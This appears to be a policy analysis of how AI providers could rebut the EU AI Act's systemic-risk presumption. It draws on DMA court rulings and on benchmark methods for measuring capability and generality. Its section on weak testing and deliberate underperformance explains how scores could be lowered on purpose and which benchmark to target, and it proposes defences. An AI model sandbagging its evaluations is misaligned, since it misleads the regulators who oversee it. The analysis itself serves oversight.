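The General Court disagreed. It inferred from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard is high. A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question, so raising doubts is not enough. The company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and the court accepted that the Commission would have erred by demanding this. But it found that the Commission had used the word "convincing" only once and had in practice applied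 the correct standard.

There may also be a higher standard for accepting a rebuttal without an investigation. ByteDance pointed out that in other decisions the Commission had distinguished arguments that justify an investigation from those that "clearly and comprehensively" show that a company doesn't meet the requirements. The court did not have to rule on that distinction, because the Commission had rejected ByteDance's arguments under the lower standard.

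The Guidelines use the wording of the lower standard, which under the DMA leads only to an investigation. But Article 52(3) of the AI Act requires the provider to "demonstrate" its case, which seems closer to the higher standard. A provider would be wise to prepare for the higher standard, because the AI Act has no investigation stage in which to strengthen a promising but incomplete case.

The court was more lenient about the kind of evidence a company may use. ByteDance argued that allowing only numerical evidence against numerical thresholds would be circular. The court agreed that evidence need not consist of figures, as long as it relates directly to one of the presumptions. It also read the list of relevant factors in recital 23 as open-ended. Otherwise, a company could hardly ever rebut the presumption of an entrenched position, because the only factor listed for it is how many years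 the service has met the thresholds.

A company also does not have to take "excessive or unrealistic" steps to rebut a presumption. The court took this principle from an earlier case outside the DMA, so an AI provider could cite it if the Commission expected tests for every conceivable misuse. The principle did not help ByteDance, which was in the best position to describe its own services but had not done so in enough detail.

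### Why ByteDance's arguments failed

ByteDance first argued that it had little impact on the EU market because its EU turnover was below 7.5 billion euros and its market value came mostly from China. The court held that turnover and market value are alternative thresholds, so missing one is not enough to rebut the presumption. The court added that ByteDance could use its wealth from China to strengthen TikTok in Europe. If cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, ByteDance had to prove it, and TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested that they did not.

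On whether TikTok was an important gateway, ByteDance made four arguments:

- **It had no "ecosystem" of connected services like those of Meta and Google.** ByteDance asserted this without explaining how its own services related to one another. TikTok had in any case grown to half the size of Facebook without the advantages that such an ecosystem was supposed to bring.
- **Its users were not locked in.** About 82% of them also used Instagram and 77% also used Facebook. But ByteDance's own data showed that more than 65% of the users of every network it listed also used two others. If this were enough, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper. ByteDance had also given no evidence of how intensively people used each platform.
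- **It was smaller than its rivals.** Half the size of Facebook is still large, and TikTok was growing. In court, ByteDance added that TikTok had only 5 to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The court refused to consider this figure because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission, and the comparison included services of other kinds, such as YouTube.
- **Businesses spent little on TikTok advertising and rarely engaged with the platform.** Businesses can also reach users through ordinary videos or influencers, and ByteDance's engagement figures covered only a small, unrepresentative group of business accounts.

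ByteDance also denied that its position was entrenched, because Meta's Reels and Google's Shorts had copied TikTok's format and were growing quickly. The court held that a position can be entrenched without being unassailable. The DMA is mainly concerned with whether companies that are not gatekeepers can compete, and Meta and Google were gatekeepers. Some users and advertisers had left TikTok, but at least as many had joined.

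Finally, ByteDance argued that designation would impose high compliance costs on a challenger and defeat the purpose of the DMA. The court held that the Commission could disregard these points because they did not address any of the three presumptions. An AI provider should expect the same answer if it argues that the duties are too expensive for a small European developer.

The most direct lesson for AI providers comes from ByteDance's argument that TikTok's users also use other platforms. ByteDance offered this as proof that TikTok was exceptional, but it was true of almost every social network. A provider would have the same problem if it argued that its customers could easily switch to another model, since that is true of most models above the threshold.

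Microsoft, by contrast, gave the Commission figures for Bing and Edge in time, and they distinguished those services from the leaders. ByteDance submitted its weaker comparison too late. Even if its figures had been complete, TikTok's size, half that of its biggest rivals, would have counted against it.

The judgment does give providers one argument against the Commission's refusal to count mitigations. The court found that the Commission was wrong to dismiss ByteDance's low EU turnover and its advertising figures as irrelevant. It also noted that recital 23 expressly excludes some arguments, such as claims about economic efficiency. The AI Act has no comparable exclusion for mitigations, so a provider could argue that the Commission invented one in paragraph 40 of the Guidelines.

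The Commission can reasonably reply that paragraph 40 rests on its view of what systemic risk is, whereas the DMA dispute was about which facts were relevant to an agreed requirement. The judgment therefore makes paragraph 40 easier to challenge but does not show that it is wrong. A provider that won this point might still fail to rebut the presumption. Neither of the Commission's errors changed the result for ByteDance, because the evidence the Commission should have considered was too weak to rebut the presumptions.

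### The appeal and the Meta judgment

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case on 12 May 2026. According to CNA's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*, the company again relied on its Asian market value and on users' habit of using several platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok.

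ByteDance also contested the standard of proof. Crofts (2026) reports in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* that the company argued it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it outright. If the Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had asked for too much, AI providers could also argue for a lower standard under the Guidelines, but they would still have to address the word "demonstrate" in Article 52(3).

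On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised the court to dismiss the appeal. He agreed that the use of other social networks does not by itself show that TikTok is not an important gateway. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reported that the judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases and that a ruling was expected in the following months.

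Meta had more success in the General Court on 3 June 2026, but only for one of the two services at issue. *Общият съд на ЕС отмени контрола на Мета над посредническа онлайн услуга* (2026), on the Bulgarian news site DeFakto.bg, carries the court's own summary. The court upheld the designation of Messenger. Meta's arguments had not manifestly called the presumptions into question, so the Commission did not have to open a market investigation. It also did not have to exclude Facebook users from Messenger's user count.

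The court annulled the designation of Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods. The Commission had relied on information from the previous three years and had not properly analysed changes Meta made to the service at the end of July 2023, just over a month before the decision. News Ghana's *Meta Loses Messenger Case But Wins On Marketplace* explains that the annulment had little practical effect, because the Commission had already removed Marketplace from the list in April 2025, when its user numbers fell below the threshold.

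The Marketplace dispute was about whether the service still let businesses offer goods or services to consumers, which it had to do to fall within its category under the DMA, so it is not an example of a successful rebuttal. The closest equivalent in the AI Act is the argument that a model is not general-purpose. But the court's reasoning is useful for other arguments, because the court judged the decision by the facts on the day the Commission adopted it. An AI provider that changes its model after notifying the Commission should report the change and explain how it affects the case, so that the Commission has to address it.

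### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that the AI Act has no market investigation. Four of the seven services that rebutted the presumption in the first round needed one. In September 2023 the Commission could respond to Microsoft's figures by examining Bing and Edge for several more months, but under the AI Act it can only accept or reject the arguments. A provider can partly make up for this by talking to the AI Office early. ByteDance met the Commission at least four times before it notified, although its rebuttal still failed.

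User numbers are easier to verify than capabilities, but the Commission and ByteDance still disagreed about which accounts counted as business users, and Bing's share depended heavily on the measure chosen. Disputes about capability are likely to be harder to resolve, since a model's results depend on the choice of tests and on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. A provider also controls much of this evidence, so the Commission has good reason to examine it more sceptically than a count of users.

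In another respect, AI providers have an advantage over ByteDance. Nobody can directly measure whether a service is an "important gateway", so ByteDance had to argue from indirect signs such as advertising revenue. Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and a provider can test capability itself. Test results showing limited capability would undermine the AI Act's presumption more directly than anything ByteDance could have submitted about TikTok.

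Early notification reduces that advantage because the provider may have only forecasts at that stage, whereas the DMA's presumption of an entrenched position is based on three years of user data.

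## Showing that the model is not among the most advanced

To rebut the presumption on capability grounds, a provider has to show that its model is clearly behind the best models available when it notifies the Commission. The evidence is mostly technical, and several kinds of error can make a strong model look weak.

### The evidence the Commission asks for

Benchmark results, actual or forecast, are the most direct evidence that the European Commission asks for in paragraph 35 of the Guidelines. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which allows direct comparison between models. A developer can forecast results with a scaling analysis, by training a series of smaller models, measuring how their scores rise with compute, and extending the curve to the full-size model.

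The Commission does not explain how it will use each technical detail it strongly advises providers to add, but it is fairly clear how these details relate to capability.

| Information | What it can tell the Commission |
|---|---|
| Architecture | How efficiently the model turns compute into capability, and whether every parameter works on every token |
| Number of parameters | The size of the model and, together with the amount of data, whether the compute estimate is plausible |
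| Number of training examples | How much material the model learned from, and whether that was a lot or a little for its size |
| Data curation and processing | Whether the data is better than the compute figure suggests, and which subjects the developer left out |
| Training techniques | Whether the model learned from a stronger model, or learned to reason step by step |
| Types of input and output | Whether the model handles images or sound as well as text, and so which tests it needs |
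| Expected tool use | Whether the model will be able to search the web, run programs or operate a computer |
| Expected context length | How long a document or task the model can handle at once |

The Commission can use these details to check the benchmark results. If a provider reports poor scores for a model with a modern architecture, carefully selected data and extensive reasoning training, the Commission has good reason to doubt the tests.

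Training technique probably matters most at present. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Among models without this training, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. A provider whose model has had no reasoning training should therefore say so, and say whether it plans to add any.

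### A standard that moves with the leaders

Under paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, the standard rises as the leading models improve, and the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how quickly this can change a model's position. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose estimated compute is nearly four times the threshold, scores about 129. When Meta released it in July 2024, it was 1 point behind the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By February 2025, it was almost 14 points behind the new leader, OpenAI's o1. If the AI Act's rules had already applied, Meta would have had no real chance of showing in July 2024 that Llama was not among the most advanced models, but could have made a credible case for the same model seven months later.

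Under paragraph 39, the further a model's training compute exceeds the threshold, the weaker the provider's case. The example model exceeds it by 8%, which is less than the 30% error that the Commission tolerates in a compute estimate, so the excess is very weak evidence of capability. Llama's excess would count for much more, and Meta would have needed correspondingly better test results to outweigh it.

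The date of the comparison can also disadvantage a provider that notifies the Commission before training starts. Suppose the model will be ready in six months. At 14 points a year, the leaders will gain about 7 points by then, but the Commission compares the future model with today's leaders. The provider can still mention the expected progress as context.

### A proposed method for measuring high-impact capabilities

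The Guidelines do not specify which benchmarks to use or how large a gap is enough. The Joint Research Centre's 2025 collection of external studies contains a proposal for both. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure that a regulator could run, or could ask providers to run themselves:

1. **Choose the benchmarks.** They should be widely accepted, public, varied, and still hard enough to separate the best models. They should also be affordable, which means roughly no more than $1,000 and three days of one skilled person's time for each. The suggested set consists of MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions), MATH level 5 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and reduced versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which the model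 works as an agent on software and machine-learning problems.
2. **Collect results for many models.** The regulator keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It rescales the columns so that benchmarks with widely spread scores do not dominate.
3. **Calculate the weights.** Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this combination is a reasonable measure of general capability.
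4. **Combine the scores.** Each model's benchmark results go into the resulting formula and produce one number.
5. **Compare with a reference model.** The regulator picks a model that it considers to be on the borderline. A model that scores lower does not have high-impact capabilities.
6. **Update everything every six months.** The regulator replaces benchmarks that have become too easy and raises the threshold as the leaders improve.

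Testing could stop early for weak models to save money. In the illustration, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next cut-offs are 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5, and only models that meet them go on to the expensive agent tests.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried the method on 33 models with the first four benchmarks. With scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, they obtained this formula:

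$$\text{Score} = 2.60 \cdot \text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27 \cdot \text{GPQA} + 2.30 \cdot \text{MATH} + 1.98 \cdot \text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

They used GPT-4o as the reference model, which put the threshold at 0.99. For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is:

$$2.60(0.732) + 3.27(0.359) + 2.30(0.452) + 1.98(0.829) - 5.25 \approx 0.51$$

The published score is 0.52, because the published weights are rounded. The table gives results for four of the models.

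| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Under this test, Llama would not count as having high-impact capabilities, despite its training compute. Qwen2.5-72B, which has less than a fifth as many parameters, scored 1.11 and would count. The method therefore corrects the kind of error a rebuttal is meant to address, where a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities because of its training compute alone.

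The ranking is fairly stable. Hobbhahn and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time and compared the new order with the old one, using a measure on which 1 means an identical order. The results were between 0.91 and 0.93, and between 0.80 and 0.88 when only two benchmarks were left. The ranking is therefore reliable enough for a model far from the threshold, but less so for one close to it. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.94 in the ranking, just below GPT-4o, and a slightly different set of benchmarks might have put it above.

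The trial was only a proof of concept, and the data has obvious faults. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a score of 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly higher than o1-preview's. The score is probably either a mistake or one of the few missing values that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated statistically. They warn that the choice of GPT-4o was arbitrary, and leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models under the Act. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position. A provider can use it as a recognised way to organise its evidence, but cannot expect the Commission to accept the result automatically.

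### Why older benchmarks hide the gap

The four benchmarks in the trial were already ageing in 2025, and by 2026 they were poor evidence of a gap between a model and the most advanced ones. When a benchmark is nearly saturated, the best models answer almost everything correctly, and a better model has little room to score higher. Epoch AI points out that models with widely different capabilities then get similar scores.

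Leaderboard figures from Tech Jacks Solutions show Gemini 3 Pro at 90.1% on MMLU-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 at 89.9%. Opus 4.7 is almost 3 points ahead on Epoch's index, so the MMLU-Pro scores don't reflect that gap and even put the two models in the opposite order. The best models are also close to the ceiling on GPQA Diamond, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval no longer distinguished the leading models.

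Their rule for retiring benchmarks may be too lenient to fix this. A benchmark counts as saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the ceiling, which is normally 100%. With top scores of 90%, MMLU-Pro would stay in the set. The regulator could lower the ceiling to allow for faulty questions, but the rule does not require it.

The effect on a rebuttal can be large. Suppose that the example model, which has an index score of 150, gets 86% on MMLU-Pro, 85% on GPQA Diamond, 96% on MATH level 5 and 95% on HumanEval, while the leader gets 90%, 93%, 99% and 98%. These figures are invented but realistic. The formula gives the example model 3.85 and the leader 4.35, a difference of 0.50. In the 2025 trial, o3-mini scored 2.11 higher than GPT-4o, although the two models are only about 12 points apart on the index. The leader in September 2026 was 17 index points ahead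 of the example model. The larger gap in capability therefore produces less than a quarter of the difference in the combined score, and an official who looked only at the old benchmarks could reasonably conclude that the example model was nearly level with the best.

Harder benchmarks show the gap much better. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.5, which has the same index score as the example model, scored below 10% on it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. The Claude Opus 4.5 score may come from an earlier version of the problem set, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 80 points.

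OpenAI claims a score of 98% on the same tier in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model. FrontierMath is therefore close to saturation too and can no longer separate the leading models from one another, though it can still separate them from a model that scores 10%. A provider can therefore still use it in a rebuttal if its own model scores well below the maximum.

Several newer benchmarks leave room at the top as well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results from November 2026:

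| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming as an agent | 69.9% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 65.5% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research as an agent | 74.6% (Claude Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The provider of the example model would have to run these tests itself, under the same conditions as the published results. It should also compare its model with several leading models, since no company is ahead on everything.

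A provider should not submit FrontierMath results alone, even if its model scores far below the most advanced models. The Commission could fairly object that the provider had picked the benchmark with the widest gap, and few people need a model that can do research mathematics to cause harm.

### How far behind the example model is

Epoch AI's index is useful here because it covers both old and new benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and gives more weight to the most informative benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

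In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 167, which was 17 points above the example model's. At 14 to 15 points a year, that gap is about 14 months of progress. This is close to the 13 months that had passed since August 2025, when GPT-5 raised the highest score to 150, the same as the example model's.

The gap is also much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which scores at the example model's level, runs from 148 to about 153. The interval for Claude Fable 5, which led the index before Astra, runs from about 159 to 166.

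The leaders have since moved further ahead. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, which draws on Epoch's data, puts the best score in November 2026 at 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. The example model is now 24 points behind that score. Fable 5.2 also leads a separate ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

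This larger gap is harder to convert into months. At 14 points a year, 24 points would take nearly 21 months, but GPT-5 had reached 150 only 15 months earlier. The best score rose unusually fast in the autumn and came close to the upper end of the range implied by Epoch's trend. If progress has sped up, each point now represents less time. Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found progress of about 29 points a year at Anthropic since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. At that rate, 24 points would take only 10 months. But METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, so the figure may not carry over to Epoch's.

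A provider would do better to count from the date when the leaders reached its model's level. This requires no assumption about the rate of progress, and an official can check the date.

The provider also needs to record which edition of the index it used, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores as new results come in. Claude Opus 5 had 159 points in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, and almost 162 in the data of 1 September. A change of 2 or 3 points matters little when the gap is 17, but it could decide a case in which the gap is 5.

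### Whether 14 months is enough

The law refers to the "most advanced models" in the plural, so a model can belong to the group without being the leader. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines define how far behind the leader a model must be to fall outside the group.

The reference models that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested give a rough idea of how large the gap must be. GPT-4o, their illustrative choice for February 2025, was about 13 points below the leader on Epoch's index at that time. For July 2025, they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic, and both were about 5 points below the leader. The example model is 17 points below the leader, so it would fall outside the most advanced group under either choice. This is only a rough guide, because they chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and did not use Epoch's index.

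The number of better models is probably more persuasive. In the data of 1 September 2026, about 40 models from ten companies scored above 150. Some are small, fast versions of larger models, and some have a lead that is within the margin of error. Even so, it would be odd to call a model one of the most advanced in the world when ten companies had released better ones.

The strongest objection is that a score of 150 was the best in the world in August 2025, when the duties began to apply. If a model with that score was dangerous enough to supervise then, the release of better models has not made it harmless, since it can still give the same help with a cyberattack.

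The legal definition is relative to the most advanced models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some models to lose the classification when the threshold rises. In practice, an attacker who can use one of 40 better models also gains little from the example model. This argument is weaker if the better models have strong safeguards and the example model has none.

The Commission might also worry that, if it accepted the argument for the example model, other providers with models at or below 150 would expect the same treatment. It might prefer to raise the compute threshold for everyone. That is a reason to change the threshold, but it does not show that this model has high-impact capabilities.

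A provider is unlikely to have a much stronger capability argument than a 14-month lag behind the most advanced models, training compute only 8% above the threshold, and consistent results on hard benchmarks. This should meet the "manifestly" standard if the tests are sound. A model 5 points behind, or about four months, would have a much weaker case because it could still be among the current products of the best half-dozen developers.

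### Weak testing and deliberate underperformance

Low scores are weak evidence of low capability if the testers did not bring out what the model can do. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 came third from last out of 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Epoch's index places R1 at almost 140, only 3 points below o1, the leader at the time. A provider that submitted R1's trial results would have presented one of the strongest models of early 2025 as one of the weakest.

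GPQA questions have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%, but R1 scored 7.1%. A score that far below chance usually means that something is wrong with the test. Providers should therefore include samples of the model's answers, the number of unfinished attempts and the limits on answer length, so that the Commission can see why the model failed.

Less obvious settings, such as reasoning effort, also affect a model's score. The Decoder reports a test of Claude Opus 5 at five levels of reasoning effort on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark. The model scored 76.7% at the lowest level, 89.8% at the third, and about 88% at the two highest. Testing only the lowest level would understate the model's ability by 13 points, and testing only the highest would also miss the best result. The provider should test several levels and report the best result.

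Refusals cause another kind of error. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Fable 5 declined some test tasks because its safeguards flagged them. Evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or pass the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This choice can more than halve a score. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the successor model scored 22.9% on SRE Bench with help from older models, but 10.7% when the tasks that needed such help, three-quarters of the total, counted as failures.

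Neither figure measures what Fable 5.1 can do on its own, because one includes another model's work and the other counts refusals as failures. This is also a legal problem for a rebuttal, because a score lowered by refusals is evidence of a mitigation, which the Commission does not accept in paragraph 40. The provider should test a version without the safeguards, or at least report refusals separately from wrong answers.

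Developers normally choose benchmark results that flatter their models, but a provider contesting the classification has an incentive to report low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a provider could cheat. It could make the model worse, either generally or on one particular benchmark, or it could test the model badly without changing it.

Under the formula, GPQA Diamond would be the best target for lowering the combined score. A drop of 10 percentage points on it lowers the score by 0.33, while the same drop on HumanEval lowers it by 0.20.

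They propose several defences:

- Providers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal it if they do.
- The regulator prescribes the test conditions in detail. For question-and-answer benchmarks, the model reasons step by step without worked examples, and the provider usually averages three runs. For agent benchmarks, the model gets a command line, a programming tool and a text editor.
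- The regulator can use hidden questions that providers have never seen.
- If the regulator gets substantially better results with the method that the provider claims to have used, the regulator's results count.

They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers avoid models with poor scores. This seems too optimistic for a rebuttal, since a provider could submit low scores to the Commission in confidence and publish better ones. The Commission should compare the submission with the provider's advertising, and the provider should explain any differences before the Commission asks.

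Hobbhahn and colleagues use standard conditions to measure relative differences, so they do not try to get the best possible performance from each model. The comparison is fair only if the conditions hold every model back equally, and R1's result shows that they may not. A careful provider would submit both the standard results and the best results it can get from its model.

Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's capabilities, because developers can tune models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. The public scores of such a model may weaken an honest provider's case, and the provider should then use new or private tests.

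### Forecasts that prove too low, and later improvements

A provider that has to notify before training starts can offer only forecasts. Average performance rises fairly predictably with compute, but Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that specific capabilities remain difficult to predict from scaling. During longer training, models can acquire abilities that smaller versions did not have.

Benchmarks add to the error because scores can stay close to zero over a wide range of capability and then rise rapidly. If the smaller models all score near zero, the provider can't tell from the curve whether the full-size model will score 5% or 50%. The provider should therefore forecast a range for general capability as well as individual scores. If the forecast for the example model were 150 and the finished model reached 156, the gap in September 2026 would shrink from 17 points to 11.

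The model can also improve after release. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149 in April 2026, more than 12 points behind the leader. The version that DeepSeek released in August scored 155, about 7 points behind. Under paragraph 23 of the Guidelines, the provider's later development of a model is part of the same model's lifecycle, even if the provider calls the improved version a new model. After a successful rebuttal, a gain of this size could therefore require the provider to notify the Commission again.

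A provider can make its case more durable by stating its plans for further training and by testing the model with the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. A model may fail a software task that it would solve if it could run programs to check its work. If the provider expects to add such tools within months of release, scores obtained without them are misleading about the model that people will use.

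### A dangerous skill behind a low average

Even an accurate general score can miss one strong and dangerous ability. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the combined score captured 69% of the variation between models. The other 31% was differences that a single number cannot show, such as a model being better at programming than its general level suggests.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. If the example model had a general score of 150 but a cybersecurity score of 162, its cybersecurity capability would match the level expected of the leading models of summer 2026. A provider that reported only the general score would leave out the most important fact about the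 model.

The cybersecurity index is especially useful because it includes many tests that do not count towards the general score. For biological and chemical weapons, the provider needs dedicated tests, since results in mathematics or programming are a poor measure of laboratory knowledge. The provider should compare its model with the most advanced models separately in each field where the Commission sees a systemic risk. If the model is 14 months behind in general but level with the best in one of those fields, the provider cannot rely on the average and has to argue that matching the best models in a single dangerous skill does not amount to high-impact capabilities.

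## Showing that the model can do only a narrow range of things

A provider that claims a "narrow scope" for its model may mean that the model can do only a few things, as with a model that can only turn speech into text. The provider may instead mean that it offers the model for only a few uses, as when a company sells a capable language model solely for summarising patients' letters.

A model that can do only a few things may not be a general-purpose model, in which case the presumption does not apply to it. The presumption still applies to a capable model sold for a single use, because selling it that way does not change what it can do.

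### What the Commission's examples have in common

To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the European Commission relies on its rule of thumb of 10^23 FLOP plus output in language (including speech and computer code), or in images or video made from text. It decided against listing the tasks that such a model must be able to perform, because general-purpose models and their uses vary too much. The Commission gives language the most weight because a model that generates it can communicate, store knowledge and reason. In its view, no other type of output brings such a wide range of capabilities.

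Under paragraph 20 of the Guidelines, whether a model is general-purpose depends on whether it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, even if the rule of thumb gives a different result. The Commission illustrates this with models trained for one purpose, each with 10^24 FLOP.

| Purpose of the model | Does the rule of thumb suggest a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes, because it generates text |
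| Generating speech from text | Yes, because it generates speech |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes |
| Filling in damaged or missing parts of images | Yes |
| Generating music from text prompts, including lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech |
| Generating sound effects | Yes, because it can produce speech, though of poor quality |
| Playing chess or video games | No, because of its type of output |
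| Modelling the weather or physical systems | No, because of its type of output |

In every case the Commission concludes that the model is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. It thinks the rule of thumb covers the two image models, although improving an existing picture is not obviously the same as generating one from text. The result would be the same if the rule did not cover them, because neither compute nor type of output determines whether a model is general-purpose.

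For providers, the most important condition is that the model can actually do only a narrow range of things. A developer's aim in training is a good reason to expect this, but does not prove it. A transcription model that also answered spoken questions, translated between languages and wrote summaries would probably be general-purpose, whatever its developer intended.

Because of the word "competently", a provider has to show only that its model isn't competent outside its field, not that it fails completely at everything there. For example, the sound-effects model can produce speech, but the content is inconsistent even over a brief conversation, so the Commission does not count conversation among its abilities.

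The examples also suggest that a model can cover many subjects without being able to do many tasks. A transcription model may handle lectures on both law and surgery, but it only transcribes them. A language model can explain, translate and calculate in either subject, and it can also write programs.

None of the models in these examples was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission has not yet shown how it would treat a narrow model above it. The same reasoning should apply to such a model, since Article 51 classifies only general-purpose models. But a model trained with more compute is more likely to have gained other abilities, so its provider would need better evidence that it is narrow.

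### Measuring generality

The Commission does not explain how to measure the range of a model's abilities, although it may use benchmarks for this in future. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, proposes measuring competence in broad kinds of thinking. This avoids some of the difficulty of counting tasks, since anyone can split one task into ten.

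They start from 14 abilities, drawn partly from research on human intelligence, and choose four as the minimum for a general-purpose model:

- **Attention and search:** focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet certain criteria.
- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** understanding ideas and expressing them, in language or another form.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations.
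- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** using numbers and rules to reach conclusions.

They leave out abilities such as physical movement, which a model can lack and still be general-purpose, and accept that other selections may be defensible.

They recommend testing with ADeLe, a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows a detailed scoring guide to rate how much of each ability each question demands. A question about a long contract, for example, may demand a lot of searching and almost no arithmetic.

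To measure a model's reasoning at level 3, the tester takes the questions that require that level of reasoning and discards any that require more than level 3 of another ability. Otherwise the model might fail a reasoning question only because the text was too hard to understand. The tester then calculates the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly. The model's score for reasoning is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

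Burden and colleagues also propose tying the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. This would make scores easier to interpret. But checking a level 5 question directly would take around 100,000 people, so the highest levels would have to depend on extrapolation and expert judgement.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. **Define what to test.** The evaluator decides which model to test and which tools it may use, since a calculator or web search can widen what it can do.
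2. **Exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks.** The instructions can be written, spoken or given through examples. This step would probably remove the chess, weather and image models from the Commission's list without any further testing.
3. **Measure the four abilities.** The evaluator uses whichever medium suits the model best, so a speech model can hear its questions.
4. **Combine the scores.** The evaluator either averages them or counts how many reach a minimum.

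Burden and colleagues scored 15 language models this way. The table shows five of them, with an ordinary average and a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores.

| Model | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |

They leave the threshold to the authorities but discuss 4.0 as a possible choice. That seems too high for the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. They name GPT-4o as a model that a threshold of 4.0 would include, but it averages 3.90 in their own results. Llama 3.1 405B would also fall below the threshold. A test that excludes either model can't be right.

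The choice of average makes little difference to these models, because each is fairly balanced across the four abilities. It would matter much more for a specialised model. Suppose that a model scores 5 for search and comprehension but only 1 for abstraction and reasoning:

$$\text{ordinary average} = \frac{5+5+1+1}{4} = 3.0 \qquad \text{harmonic mean} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{1}} \approx 1.7$$

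This model ranks well above GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ordinary average but well below it on the harmonic mean. It would also fail another rule that Burden and colleagues suggest, which requires at least three of the four abilities to reach the threshold. A provider with such a lopsided model should therefore submit all four scores, not just an average.

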